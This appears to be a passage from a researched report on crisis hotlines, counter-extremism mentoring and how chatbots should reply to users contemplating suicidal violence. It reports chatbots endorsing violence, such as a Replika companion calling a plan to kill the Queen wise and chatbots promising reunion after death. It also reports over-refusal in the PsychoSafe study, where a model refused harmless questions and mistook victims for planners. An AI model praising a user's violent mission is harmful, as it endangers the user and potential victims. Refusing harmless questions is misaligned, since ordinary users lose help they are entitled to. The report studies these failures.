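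Comparisons among callers are more useful than the headline figures. In the 2025 study, callers who felt that the counsellor had connected with them were more likely to say that the call had helped a lot, and less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since. The odds of saying that it helped a lot roughly doubled with each step up a four-level scale of connection. A referral to mental health services had no clear relation to any of the study's three outcomes. Grateful callers may simply rate their counsellors more kindly, but these results don't support the idea that calls work mainly by referring people to other services.

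Feeling better by the end of a call may also reduce the risk of suicidal acts later. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 1,656 young people in China for a year after they called a hotline. During that year, 278 reported a suicidal act and seven died by suicide. Those whose distress and suicidal intent eased soon after the call were at lower risk, though they may have had less severe problems to begin with.

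### Attempts and deaths

The best evidence on what people do, rather than how they feel, comes from hospitals. In *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-Up vs Usual Care* (2018), Barbara Stanley and colleagues studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. At five of the departments, 1,186 patients made a safety plan with staff and received follow-up phone calls. The 454 patients at the other four had the usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of the first group and 5.3% of the second showed suicidal behaviour, a difference of about one person for every 44 treated. Patients in the first group also had about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

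The departments weren't randomly assigned, so the five may have been better in other ways. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the calls. A plan without follow-up, which is all that many callers to a crisis line would get, might help less.

In a study published in April 2026, Vishal Patel and colleagues compared US suicides after the launch of the 988 crisis line with the number expected from earlier trends. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 between the launch and the end of 2024, compared with 39,901 expected. Deaths were 18.2% below expectation in the ten states where answered calls had risen most, and 10.6% below in the ten where they had risen least.

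We would expect that gap if 988 saves lives. Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, adds that the researchers saw no similar change in England. But the ten states with the smallest rise in calls did nearly as well as the country as a whole, so something else was probably reducing suicides too. Ueda-Ballmer points out that states where more people call may be investing more in prevention generally. The study is encouraging, but we can't credit the hotline with all 4,372 "missing" deaths.

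### What randomized trials could settle

No randomized trial has compared calling a crisis line with not calling one, and such a trial would mean turning suicidal people away. People tend to call at their worst moment, and many would soon have felt better anyway. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how much of callers' improvement came from the call.

Researchers can randomize smaller things, such as training. In 2008 and 2009, Gould's team trained counsellors at 17 centres in suicide intervention, in random order, and listened to 1,507 calls. Callers who reached a counsellor trained this way were more likely to seem less depressed, suicidal and overwhelmed by the end. Training doesn't always help, though. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) describes a non-randomized trial in which counsellors at a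 Dutch chat service learned motivational interviewing, a method of drawing out people's own reasons for change. Users improved by about as much as they did with the service's existing method.

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a review by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, found initial evidence that crisis lines work, though the research was limited. Researchers could randomly vary the number of follow-up calls or the wording of the first question about suicide without denying anyone help.

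### Sending help without consent

The 988 network tells counsellors to try the least invasive option first, such as a safety plan, a friend who can come over or a mobile mental health team. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) allows them to send police or an ambulance without consent only as a last resort, but requires them to do so if that point comes. A supervisor must be available at all hours, and supervisors review every case in which the centre requested emergency services, ideally within 72 hours.

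Other lines have different rules. Trans Lifeline, which is run by and for transgender people, doesn't send emergency services without the caller's consent. Samaritans, in Britain, has traditionally placed more weight than 988 on a caller's right to decide, although it makes exceptions. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* found that staff at the British helplines it studied could alert emergency services only if the young person had shared their details, and that some staff were uneasy about calling the police.

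Involuntary intervention is uncommon on 988. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) gathered reports from local centres on nearly two million calls over four years. Centres sent emergency services in about 2% of calls, with or without the caller's consent. Among callers at imminent risk, a quarter agreed to have emergency services sent, and another quarter had them sent without their agreement. These involuntary dispatches made up 16,402 calls, or about one in 120 of the total. The figure is rough because not all centres reported and those that did recorded these cases in different ways. In older data from four centres, the share of calls that led to an emergency dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, so a caller's chance of having emergency services sent may have depended a good deal on which centre answered.

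Doing too little is also dangerous. Drapeau describes a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened in on calls and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent help in six cases. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor took no emergency action. The findings led the network to write its first rules on imminent risk.

Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the network, defends overriding a caller's wishes in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of* (2022), citing research that people usually remain ambivalent about dying until the end. On that view, a counsellor who overrides the caller is acting on the wish for help that led them to call. Vibrant also concedes that forced hospital stays can do harm and that the effectiveness of police in preventing suicide is questionable.

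Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to interventions without consent. One argument against them is that fear of the police keeps people from calling or speaking openly. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement, 40% that they would be forced into hospital and 23% that they could end up in jail. A young adult interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* found it easier to open up by text because the service couldn't find out where they lived.

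Nobody has counted how many lives involuntary rescue saves or how many people it frightens away from calling. Rescuing someone who is already dying is easier to defend than sending police to someone who has only refused to make a safety plan. Telling callers at the start when the line may send help without their consent would at least spare them a surprise, though some would then say less.

### Callers who also talk of killing others

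Crisis counsellors have few written rules for handling a caller who threatens somebody else. The 988 policy and its guide define imminent risk as a risk of suicide, and they give no procedure for such a caller. The courses that the policy names cover safety assessment and involuntary intervention. Joiner's earlier standards did include thoughts of killing other people and a history of violence, but as signs that the caller was at risk of suicide, so a counsellor could follow them without ever asking who the target was.

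In practice, lines seem to go further. Trans Lifeline says that hotlines assess the risk of imminent harm to others as well as to the caller. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review of phone and text services, says that these services typically contact emergency responders only when the caller or someone else is at risk of imminent harm. Samaritans has long listed warnings of terrorism among its exceptions to confidentiality. Individual 988 centres must also write their own policies, some of which may cover threats in more detail.

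Someone who says he will die tonight and take others with him fits the 988 definition of imminent risk, so a counsellor could send police on that ground alone. A man who denies being suicidal and talks of an attack next month is a harder case, because he could truthfully answer no to both required questions. Counsellors are allowed to reword the questions, so they could ask whether he expects to be alive after the attack, but nothing in the guide would prompt them to.

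None of the outcome studies measured whether a call made anyone less likely to hurt other people. Listening, delaying action and moving a weapon out of reach should still help with a caller who might hurt others. The safety plan would need more care, because the friends he lists to call may admire attackers.

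## What do counter-extremism workers do, and does it work?

People who ring a crisis line have usually decided to ask for help, but counter-extremism workers often deal with people who haven't, because a school or court sent them or the worker approached them. Clients of these programs may also see the same mentor for a year, while a crisis call may last half an hour.

Exit programs help people leave violent movements. Former neo-Nazis helped found Exit Sweden in 1998 and EXIT-Germany in 2000, and both programs at first served neo-Nazis. In the United States, former white supremacists set up Life After Hate to do similar work. Channel, a British scheme that takes on some of those reported to Prevent, tries to reach people earlier, often before they have joined a group or broken the law. Its mentors need Home Office approval and meet clients one to one.

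### First contact and trust

EXIT-Germany normally waits for people to get in touch, because somebody who calls has already begun to leave. To reach those who hadn't called, it gave away 250 T-shirts with a nationalist design at a far-right rock festival in 2011. The design came off in the wash and left a message saying the wearer could change too, with an offer of help. A Channel client may not have taken a first step himself. He learns that somebody has reported him and may well treat the mentor as a kind of policeman.

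*Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on programs that assess each client and plan his support individually. Support seemed to go best when it fitted the client's needs and came from skilled workers who suited him and could win his trust. Former extremists have an advantage here, because a client can't easily accuse them of not understanding him.

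They can't treat mental illness, though, and this matters more with people who act alone. In *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*, Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues (2025) cite an American study in which 40.4% of far-right lone attackers had a confirmed mental-health diagnosis, against 7.5% of far-right terrorists who belonged to groups. The researchers also looked at 34 programs in 22 countries for people already involved in violent extremism. Of the 24 programs with some description of their staff, 15 involved psychologists, therapists or other mental-health professionals.

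### Practical help, doubt and family

Much of the early work is practical rather than ideological. Someone leaving a neo-Nazi group may need a flat where his old friends won't find him, help removing tattoos, and a person who will answer the phone when he is lonely and thinking of going back. He may also need a job, which could give him another way to matter.

Some workers explore a client's doubts through motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people with drinking problems. Workers who use it assume that the client already has reasons both to change and to stay as he is. If the worker argues for change, the client will defend staying as he is and may talk himself further into it. So the worker asks open questions, repeats back what she has understood, and listens for anything that points towards change. Suppose a man says that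 the movement is his family, and mentions that he missed his daughter's birthday to go on a march. The worker asks about the birthday rather than attacking the movement, and perhaps asks what he would like his daughter to think of him in ten years. If he wants to act on his answers, they plan a small step.

The method is easy to confuse with agreeing, so a worker has to choose which of a client's remarks to take up. Warmly repeating his praise of martyrs, for example, would strengthen his reasons to stay involved.

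It is hard to know how many programs work this way, because Muibu and colleagues could identify a specific therapy in only ten of the 34. They found motivational interviewing in one, PRISM, an Australian program for convicted terrorists and other prisoners thought to be at risk. The prison service in England and Wales has also piloted a motivational program. For *Intervening with Extremist Offenders*, Dean, Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 22 participants and 22 staff about how that pilot and a companion program on identity had gone.

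Many workers also involve relatives. Hayat, a German service that grew out of EXIT-Germany, advises parents whose children are drifting towards jihadist groups. Its counsellors encourage them to keep in contact and avoid constant arguments about religion, so that the child still has someone outside the group to talk to. *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Kolbe that tested a similar approach. Among at-risk young people in a group program, those who also had individual support at home had about a fifth of the odds of joining a violent extremist group. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.90, so the true benefit could be very large or slight, and the reviewers judged the study to have a serious risk of bias.

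### Leaving violence or changing beliefs

Programs have different goals. Some aim only for disengagement, in which the client gives up violence, while others aim for deradicalization, in which he also gives up his extremist identity and worldview. EXIT-Germany regards an exit as complete only when the person has examined his old ideology and rejected it. Exit Sweden has traditionally put more weight on building a new life, and its staff tend not to discuss ideology until the client wants to.

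The argument for changing beliefs is that a man who still thinks his enemies deserve to die may return to the extremist movement when his new job ends. But beliefs are hard to observe and easy to fake, and holding them is usually legal. People are also likely to resent attempts to talk them out of a sacred value.

The limited evidence favours disengagement (ending violence and helping people back into society) over trying to change beliefs. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* started from 11,836 studies and found 17 reasonably solid evaluations of work with people already involved in extremism. Attempts to change beliefs were harder to carry out and, on average, less effective than disengagement. Education, job training and social activities succeeded more often than religious classes or online challenges to ideology. The reviewers stress that the studies had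 serious flaws. Programs may also reserve their religious classes for the most committed prisoners, which would make the classes look less effective than they are.

The two aims differ less for someone close to violent self-sacrifice. He needs to give up the belief that the cause requires him to kill and die, and he could do that while keeping his other beliefs.

### Messages from strangers

ISD, which later ran the test of ten chatbots, has tried this work through private messages on Facebook. This is the closest human precedent for a chatbot's position, because the workers communicated only by text and knew little about the other person.

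*One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow, 2016) describes a first pilot in which former extremists sent 76 messages to people who seemed drawn to violent groups. The project typically paid about a dollar a message to get past Facebook's equivalent of a spam folder, and over 60% of recipients saw their message. Of those who did, 63% on the North American far right and 42% of British Islamists replied. Messages about a paragraph long did best, as did those that drew on the sender's own life and offered help without judgment. Senders who used false names for safety got slightly more replies but found it harder to keep a conversation going, and one recipient complained that the sender was "hiding behind a name".

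*Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes a later, larger attempt, funded by Facebook. ISD collected more than 42,000 accounts from public pages that attracted extremists. Software narrowed these to about 7,000 whose owners seemed to use violent or dehumanizing language. Staff examined 1,600 of those by hand and selected 814, about half, as showing signs of radicalization.

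The ten people who sent the messages were former extremists, survivors of attacks and professional counsellors. They did not say at first that they were working for a counter-extremism project, but had to admit it if asked. They stopped writing to anyone who ignored two messages.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for contact | 814 | |
| Contacted | 569 | 70% |
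| Replied | 112 | 20% |
| Had a conversation of five or more messages | 76 | 68% |
| Showed a possible sign of change | 8 | 11% |

ISD looked for three signs of change: a hint that the conversation had changed the person's views, an admission that their posts could hurt people, or a wish to continue talking another way, such as by phone. Two in five of those who hinted that their views had changed then stopped posting extremist material on their own pages. With only eight successes in all, that is at most three people, and they may have moved to somewhere less public.

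Eight out of 569 is a low rate (1.4%), but the messages came from strangers and landed in a second inbox that many people never open. People aged 18 to 30 were more than four times as likely to reply as those over 60. Islamists replied more often than the far-right group (26% against 16%), probably because most of the Islamists were under 30 and most of the far-right group were over 45. In the first pilot, the far-right group replied more often.

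ISD's results on tone are less clear than its advice. The summary recommends a casual tone or a "meditative" one, which asks people to consider why they hold their views. Those tones drew the most replies, but the senders also used them most. An argumentative tone seemed to get more replies from the far right, and a meditative tone seemed to get more from Islamists. Once someone had replied, tone had no notable connection with whether they stayed in the conversation.

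The best sender asked people to say more about what they were sharing, then offered a mild objection, such as not understanding why there was so much violence in the world. More forceful senders also got replies, but their conversations were less likely to show signs of change. Vague small talk, such as a remark about the recipient's passion for Jane Austen, also did badly.

All eight conversations with signs of change dealt openly with extremism, but this doesn't prove that raising the subject helps, since a long conversation has more chances to reach it. The most successful sender also replied fastest and had one conversation of more than 500 exchanges, so it is hard to separate the effects of speed and skill. If speed made the difference, a chatbot would have an advantage because it always replies quickly.

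Seven people asked why a stranger was writing to them and learned about the project. Six ended the conversation, and the seventh carried on angrily. People were evidently willing to talk about extremism but hated discovering that they had been singled out for intervention. A chatbot's user has at least started the conversation himself, but he would still have good reason to feel deceived if he found out that a companion chatbot had been trying to change his politics for a month.

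### Measuring whether it works

ISD had no comparison group, so some of the eight might have changed anyway. Most of the field has the same problem. In their 2024 review, Lewis and colleagues found 47 studies of individually planned programs, and none had a design strong enough to show whether the programs reduce radicalization. Their later review of work with young people included 29 studies, and only Kolbe's had a strong enough design. They point out that this doesn't mean the programs fail, or that prosecuting people would work better.

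*Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism* (Jugl, Lösel and colleagues, 2021) reports the most favourable figure, an average effect of 0.50, which is moderate by the usual standards of psychology. The average comes from nine usable evaluations, found by screening about 14,000 reports. Only one of the nine was a randomized trial, and several had little to do with people close to committing violence. One program was a single lecture to Pakistani students on their perceptions of Jews. Another was a weekend course in Scotland for 21 people, including professionals, with an average age of 42.

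*Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 12 trials of messages that contradict extremist stories, but the participants were mainly students. Randomized trials are harder to run with people who might attack someone, because few officials would agree to leave a control group without help.

Even if they agreed, attacks are so rare that a trial would have to be very large. If 1% of clients would otherwise commit a violent offence and a program cut this to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate Channel has recently adopted cases, supplying them would take more than five years. Researchers therefore tend to measure attitudes instead, but clients often have a reason to give the answers expected of them.

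In 2018 David Webber and colleagues reported on about 600 detained members of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Those who went through a full rehabilitation program became less extreme over a year than those who received very little of it. But the army had already destroyed the Tigers, and detainees who hope to go home will want to sound moderate.

Voluntary programs have a different bias, because people who ask for help leaving have usually started to leave. EXIT-Germany has reported that about 3% of the people it helped returned to extremism, but nobody knows how many of them would have returned without its help. The British government said that more than 300 people had completed Channel with reduced vulnerability, but Davey and colleagues note that it didn't publish how it had measured vulnerability.

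The programs also tend to evaluate themselves. ISD both ran Counter Conversations and scored the results. In CREST's *Measuring progress in a CVE program*, a Canadian organization describes a method for tracking its own clients over three years. It developed the method partly because police investigators wanted convincing evidence before sending people to such programs. Its staff know their clients better than an outsider would, but they also need the program to look successful. Valdebenito and Eisner (2025) have published a plan for an analysis of the whole field (*Protocol*), which would help compare programs but can't supply the missing control groups.

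### Backfire and stigma

Some programs probably do harm. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Primary and Secondary Prevention Programs* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) covers 33 studies of earlier prevention work. The harmful effects came mostly from programs that singled out ethnic or religious groups or relied on surveillance. Identity fusion theory would predict this.

Nobody knows how often programs backfire. Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies (2022) says there are too few evaluations to test the criticism that programs make people worse, or to weigh the risks against the benefits. In Counter Conversations, some people answered aggressively or blocked the sender, and ISD couldn't tell whether the message had hardened their views. ISD argued that leaving people to post violent material unopposed is also risky, which may be true but would justify almost any program.

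The harm from stigma is harder to measure. A teenager who only repeated something from the internet may come to think of himself as an extremist because adults treat him as one. This is one reason Lewis and colleagues favour keeping young people out of the criminal justice system and focusing on their wider needs. *Preventing Violent Extremism through Mentoring* (Bourgeois-Guérin, Saules and colleagues, 2025), a study of a program in Quebec, adds that research seldom includes the views of the people most affected, so it could easily miss this kind of harm.

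### Clients who expect to die

One of ISD's rules for urgent cases covered anyone who expressed an immediate intent to harm "themselves or others", two dangers that the large AI companies handle separately. Staff checked the conversations daily and could make a police report. In the first pilot, several people seemed about to leave for Syria, and staff referred them to police contacts in Channel.

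When there is no emergency, workers may turn to someone with religious authority. From 2002, the Yemeni judge Hamoud al-Hitar debated scripture with jailed militants. Both sides agreed that the loser would accept the winner's view. He didn't ask the men to be less devout, which fits the devoted actor account. Yemen released more than 300 of them, but some reportedly went to fight in Iraq. They may have accepted that violence at home was wrong and still thought it a duty elsewhere. If a prisoner sees the scholar as a government employee, the scholar will have less influence, however good his arguments are.

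Workers can also involve the family, because a mother can ask her son not to die without having to win an argument about theology. But they need to learn about the family first, because some parents support the cause or are part of what their child wants to escape.

The account of a woman who turned back from an attack suggests that a personal memory can also matter. In 2002 Arin Ahmed, a Palestinian student, travelled to the Israeli city of Rishon LeZion to carry out a suicide attack. She later said that seeing the people there reminded her of an Israeli girl she had once known, and she asked herself how she could do such a thing. She went home, but the teenager who had come with her killed two people. Like Chail, Ahmed was speaking in custody and had reason to present herself well. Workers could use stories like hers, and the first ISD pilot suggests that personal stories hold attention.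 But there seem to be no trials of using such stories, religious argument or family contact with people who expected to die.

A client may also pretend to have changed. In 2009 a Saudi militant said he wanted to surrender and got a meeting with Prince Muhammad bin Nayef, who oversaw the country's rehabilitation program. He then blew himself up, slightly injuring the prince.

### Could a chatbot do some of this work?

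Practitioners have begun to debate whether chatbots could help in prevention work, but they have few results to draw on. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews held with prevention workers in 2025. One argument for chatbots is that existing online methods are weak. An advertisement or a warning on a post gets one click at most, whereas a chatbot can continue the conversation, adapt to the person and respond at any hour. Some people may also find it easier to admit an ugly thought to a machine. In mental health, chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy have shown some success in getting people to seek help, but Blasiak says the benefits remain largely untested in work against extremism.

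Dukić and colleagues cautiously support using chatbots in prevention. Claude was the only chatbot they tested that consistently calmed conversations down while recognizing where they might lead, and they take this as a sign that chatbots could help. They suggest limited roles under human supervision, such as de-escalating early conversations and pointing people to support, with independent evaluation and advice from experienced practitioners.

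The practitioners in Blasiak's workshops all thought that chatbots should support human relationships and never replace them. They worried about who would run such a system and what would happen to the things people told it. A user who thought a person was helping him and then discovered it was an AI might never ask for help again. Some also objected that a chatbot built on the norms of rich Western countries could impose them on everyone else. Practitioners also disagree about how to approach someone in the early stages and when to call in more help, so it is unclear whose method a chatbot would follow.

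Long conversations also carry risks. The *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) from GIFCT, a technology-industry body that works against terrorism, warns that extremists could use companion chatbots to build attachment in vulnerable people and isolate them. A prevention chatbot would rely on much the same attachment to keep a user talking.

Blasiak would limit prevention chatbots to low-risk, early cases. That is sensible for a charity's purpose-built chatbot, though it would probably have trouble attracting the people it was meant for. Those people already use general-purpose chatbots, but these can't be restricted to early cases, and none of their users has agreed to have a mentor.

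## What should the chatbot itself say?

No researcher has compared how different replies affect people preparing to kill and die, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so safely. Advice on wording has to come from crisis lines, counter-extremism work and experiments on people with less dangerous beliefs. The user hasn't asked for counselling and may have come to talk about a war, so the reply has to make sense to him as part of that conversation.

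### The parts of a reply

A reply to someone who may be in danger can include up to six parts. A reply that used all six would read like a form, and early in a conversation the first part is often enough.

| Part | Possible wording | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the story behind it | "Being laughed at over your brother would hurt anyone." | Mostly judgment, though crisis callers who felt a connection reported more benefit |
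| Ask about dying and about harming others | "Do you expect to be alive afterwards? Would anyone else be hurt?" | Trials for questions about suicide, judgment for questions about violence |
| Refuse practical help and say why | "I won't help with that, because people would die." | Judgment |
| Look for doubts, people and obligations | "What has stopped you so far?" | Indirect evidence from crisis lines and prisons |
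| Slow things down | "You don't have to decide this tonight." | Good evidence for suicide, none for attacks |
| Bring in a human | "Who could you be with this evening?" | Some evidence for suicide, none for attacks |

It is hard for a chatbot to acknowledge a user's feeling without also sympathising with his explanation for it. Dukić and colleagues found many replies that both corrected a user's claim and accommodated it. A user looking for agreement will probably remember the accommodating part. In simulated conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the greatest risk where ordinarily supportive behaviour fed the user's particular vulnerability. For example, telling a tired student that his work matters is kind, but the same words could encourage a manic user who believes he has a mission.

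The chatbot should ask about dying and about harming others separately, since the answers may differ. It should ask only when something in the conversation suggests that the user may be considering one or the other. A mourner who calls her son a martyr has given no reason for either question. The answers help the chatbot respond to the right problem, but it would refuse to help with an attack whatever the user said.

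When the chatbot refuses a request, it should name the harm that could result, including harm to the user. "I can't discuss that" sounds as if the user has triggered a filter, and they may try other words. The chatbot should keep its reason general, because explaining which detail made the request dangerous could help the user rephrase it.

The chatbot can best draw out a user's doubts by asking questions, as in motivational interviewing. It should take particular care when discussing obligations with someone who sees his death as a duty. Telling him that he owes nobody anything would contradict what he cares about most, whereas asking who else depends on him lets him weigh that duty against his duties to them.

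### What it should never say

Most obviously, a chatbot should not agree with a user's violent mission. Sarai, Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika companion, called his plan to kill the Queen wise. A chatbot can also agree less directly, by admiring a user's training for the mission or continuing a role play in which the mission is real.

The chatbot should never promise a reunion after death, as chatbots reportedly did to Chail, "Pierre" and Jonathan Gavalas. A believer may already expect to see his dead brother again, and the chatbot doesn't need to dispute that. But it can't know that dying this way would reunite them, and telling him so would give him a reason to die.

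Praise for sacrifice is harder to rule out, because religions and nations honour people who died for others, and a chatbot should be able to discuss those people with respect. But it should not praise a death that the user is considering for himself. In the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots' replies worsened earlier and faster when users wanted their state of mind glorified or wanted to depend on the chatbot.

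A chatbot shouldn't speak as a religious authority, even to discourage violence. "God forbids this" might stop somebody, but a user who accepts rulings from a chatbot could later coax a different one out of it. The chatbot can report that many scholars in the user's tradition reject the killing of civilians, as long as it makes clear that this is their view.

The chatbot also should not promise secrecy or tell the user "I'm the only one who understands you." The promise would be false wherever staff may read flagged chats, and the claim would push the user further from people who could help. OpenAI says its version of ChatGPT for teenagers should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, according to *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Chail and Gavalas were both adults, so adults who talk about dying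 need the same protection.

These prohibitions rest on judgment and a handful of cases. Nobody could ethically run a trial in which half the chatbots promised paradise.

### A worked conversation

Suppose a 24-year-old called Daniel is talking to a general-purpose chatbot. Daniel, his war and his messages are invented, and his religion is unspecified because the replies should work for any religion.

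He first writes that his brother died in an air strike three weeks ago and that his colleagues "just carried on eating lunch". A good reply would be "I'm so sorry about your brother. That sounds like a lonely lunch. What was he like?" This is better than offering condolences, five tips for coping with grief and a crisis number. Nothing so far suggests danger, and the question suits anyone who is grieving. Crisis counsellors also start by listening, though the exact wording here is a matter of judgment.

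Daniel then says his manager told him, in front of everyone, to get over it, and that he stood there "like a dog". The chatbot might try to take his side by replying, "People like that will never see you as human." That would extend one man's cruelty to a whole class of people. It could instead say, "That was a cruel thing to say to you, and in front of everyone. Is there anybody around you who knew your brother?" This takes the humiliation seriously, consistent with significance quest theory, and keeps the blame on the manager. Asking the question also lets the chatbot begin to learn whether Daniel is alone.

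In his third message, Daniel writes that everyone in that country wanted the war and none of them are innocent. The chatbot could reply, "I don't think that's true. Tens of thousands of people there marched against this war. You can be furious with whoever ordered the strike without blaming all of them." This answers him with one relevant fact because he has made a factual claim that helps to justify killing. A 600-word history of the conflict would be a poor answer, and so would "I understand why you see it that way." Of the six replies, this short correction has the most support from experiments with AI.

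Next Daniel writes, "At least his death meant something. I want a worthy death, not this life." A good reply would be "I want to be sure I understand. Are you thinking about dying soon? And in what you're imagining, does anyone else get hurt?" Trials suggest that asking about suicide does no harm, but asking the second question is a judgment call. If he answers that he meant dying in old age with something to be proud of, the chatbot should accept that and go back to talking about his life. The worst reply would be to call his message brave. Sending a suicide hotline number without asking anything would also be a mistake, since he may not think of a worthy death as suicide.

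Instead, he says that he wouldn't come back from it and neither would some of them. He has told nobody else, and he asks whether he would be with his brother again. "You'll be together, and I'll be with you until then" would be a disastrous reply. The chatbot could say, "I can't tell you that. I'm an AI, and I can't speak for God. You shouldn't do this. You would die, and so would people with families like yours. What has stopped you so far?" This reply openly opposes the killing without challenging his faith. In asking the final question, the chatbot assumes that he has doubts, as most suicidal callers do, but nobody knows how often would-be attackers have them.

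Daniel answers that his mother would have nobody left, then asks for help choosing a time and place. The chatbot should refuse and return to what he said about his mother: "No, I won't help with any part of this, because people would be killed. You said your mother would have nobody left. Can you call her now, or go to someone you trust? Stay away from anything you could use to hurt someone, and don't decide anything else tonight. If you think you might act, call emergency services." A bare "I can't help with that" would ignore what he just said about her. The chatbot suggests calling his mother because he brought her up. If he had been angry with her, it should have asked who else he could call. Even a good reply may not be enough at this point, so the company also has to decide what else to do.

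### What developers tell their models

OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning help that could enable someone to commit violence. The models may still answer neutral questions about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, but without details that someone could act on. When users are in distress, ChatGPT should calm the situation and point them to outside help. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should give basic safety information or point to emergency services whenever a life is at risk, even if an operator has limited what it may discuss.

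These rules agree well with the parts of the reply that acknowledge distress, refuse practical help and bring in a human. They offer less guidance on asking about a death that the user doesn't regard as suicide, or on drawing out his doubts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental-health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standards. But that work was about distress, and a user who believes he has a mission may not seem distressed.

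### Testing a more helpful refusal

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to build some of these ideas into refusals. They gathered 8,019 requests from existing safety tests, covering suicide and self-harm, violence, weapons, sexual crimes and drugs. They paired each request with a reply that refuses kindly, then offers a short calming or self-help step, points to outside help and closes with something supportive.

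They then gave one version of an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, detailed written instructions on how to reply like this, and retrained another version on the example replies. An AI judge scored the answers to 500 new requests. A separate test, XSTest, measured how each version handled harmless questions that sound dangerous and unsafe questions with similar wording.

| Measure | Ordinary instructions | PsychoSafe instructions | Retrained model |
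|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Pointed to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Relevance to the request (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall score (0 to 100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| XSTest: refused harmless questions, fully or partly | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| XSTest: refused unsafe questions, fully or partly | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |

The instructions clearly changed the model's behaviour. The overall score is less impressive than it looks, because the judge gave credit for suggesting outside help, which the instructions told the model to do. The judge agreed only moderately with two human raters. More importantly, nobody measured how the replies affected users, and every request was a single message. Barmina and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not evidence of clinical benefit.

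With the new instructions, the model refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions, about twice as many as before. That would be a serious drawback, since almost everyone who mentions martyrdom to a chatbot is harmless. The retrained model often responded with a generic crisis script, sometimes to plain factual questions. It also mistook some victims and witnesses for people planning harm. A model that makes this mistake might answer Daniel's first message, about his brother's death, by asking him to reflect on the consequences of violence.

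When a message raises several dangers, the PsychoSafe instructions put suicide first and then add help for the other dangers. For a user who wants to kill and die, the reply would at least address both. But if he denies being suicidal, an opening about suicide could make him stop reading before the reply addresses his intent to kill others.

### Arguing with beliefs or leaving them alone

Many counter-extremism workers avoid arguing about ideology, at least at first, because arguing can make a client defend his beliefs harder. But a chatbot that never disagrees may seem to agree, and arguing has had surprisingly good results in experiments with AI.

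In the best-known study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their own theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. Costello told Axios that this was "not a miracle cure" (*Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024).

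In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then tried to find out why it worked by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first of their two experiments, 1,290 participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard, with tailored evidence | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
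| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the standard one. Without evidence, the AI relied on stories and appeals to feeling, and in 91% of its first messages it acknowledged the believer's emotions and asked him to think about the people affected. Each comparison was likely to detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so the experiment could have missed smaller differences. Still, it is good evidence that facts produce most of the effect when the belief concerns a matter of fact.

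Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested beliefs closer to extremism in an experiment with 1,224 Americans. Talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the evidence reduced belief by 13.1 points more than talking about working from home did. Telling people only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory had less than a third of that effect. About half of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The conversation was less effective with the most antisemitic participants, whom a counter-extremism worker would most want to reach.

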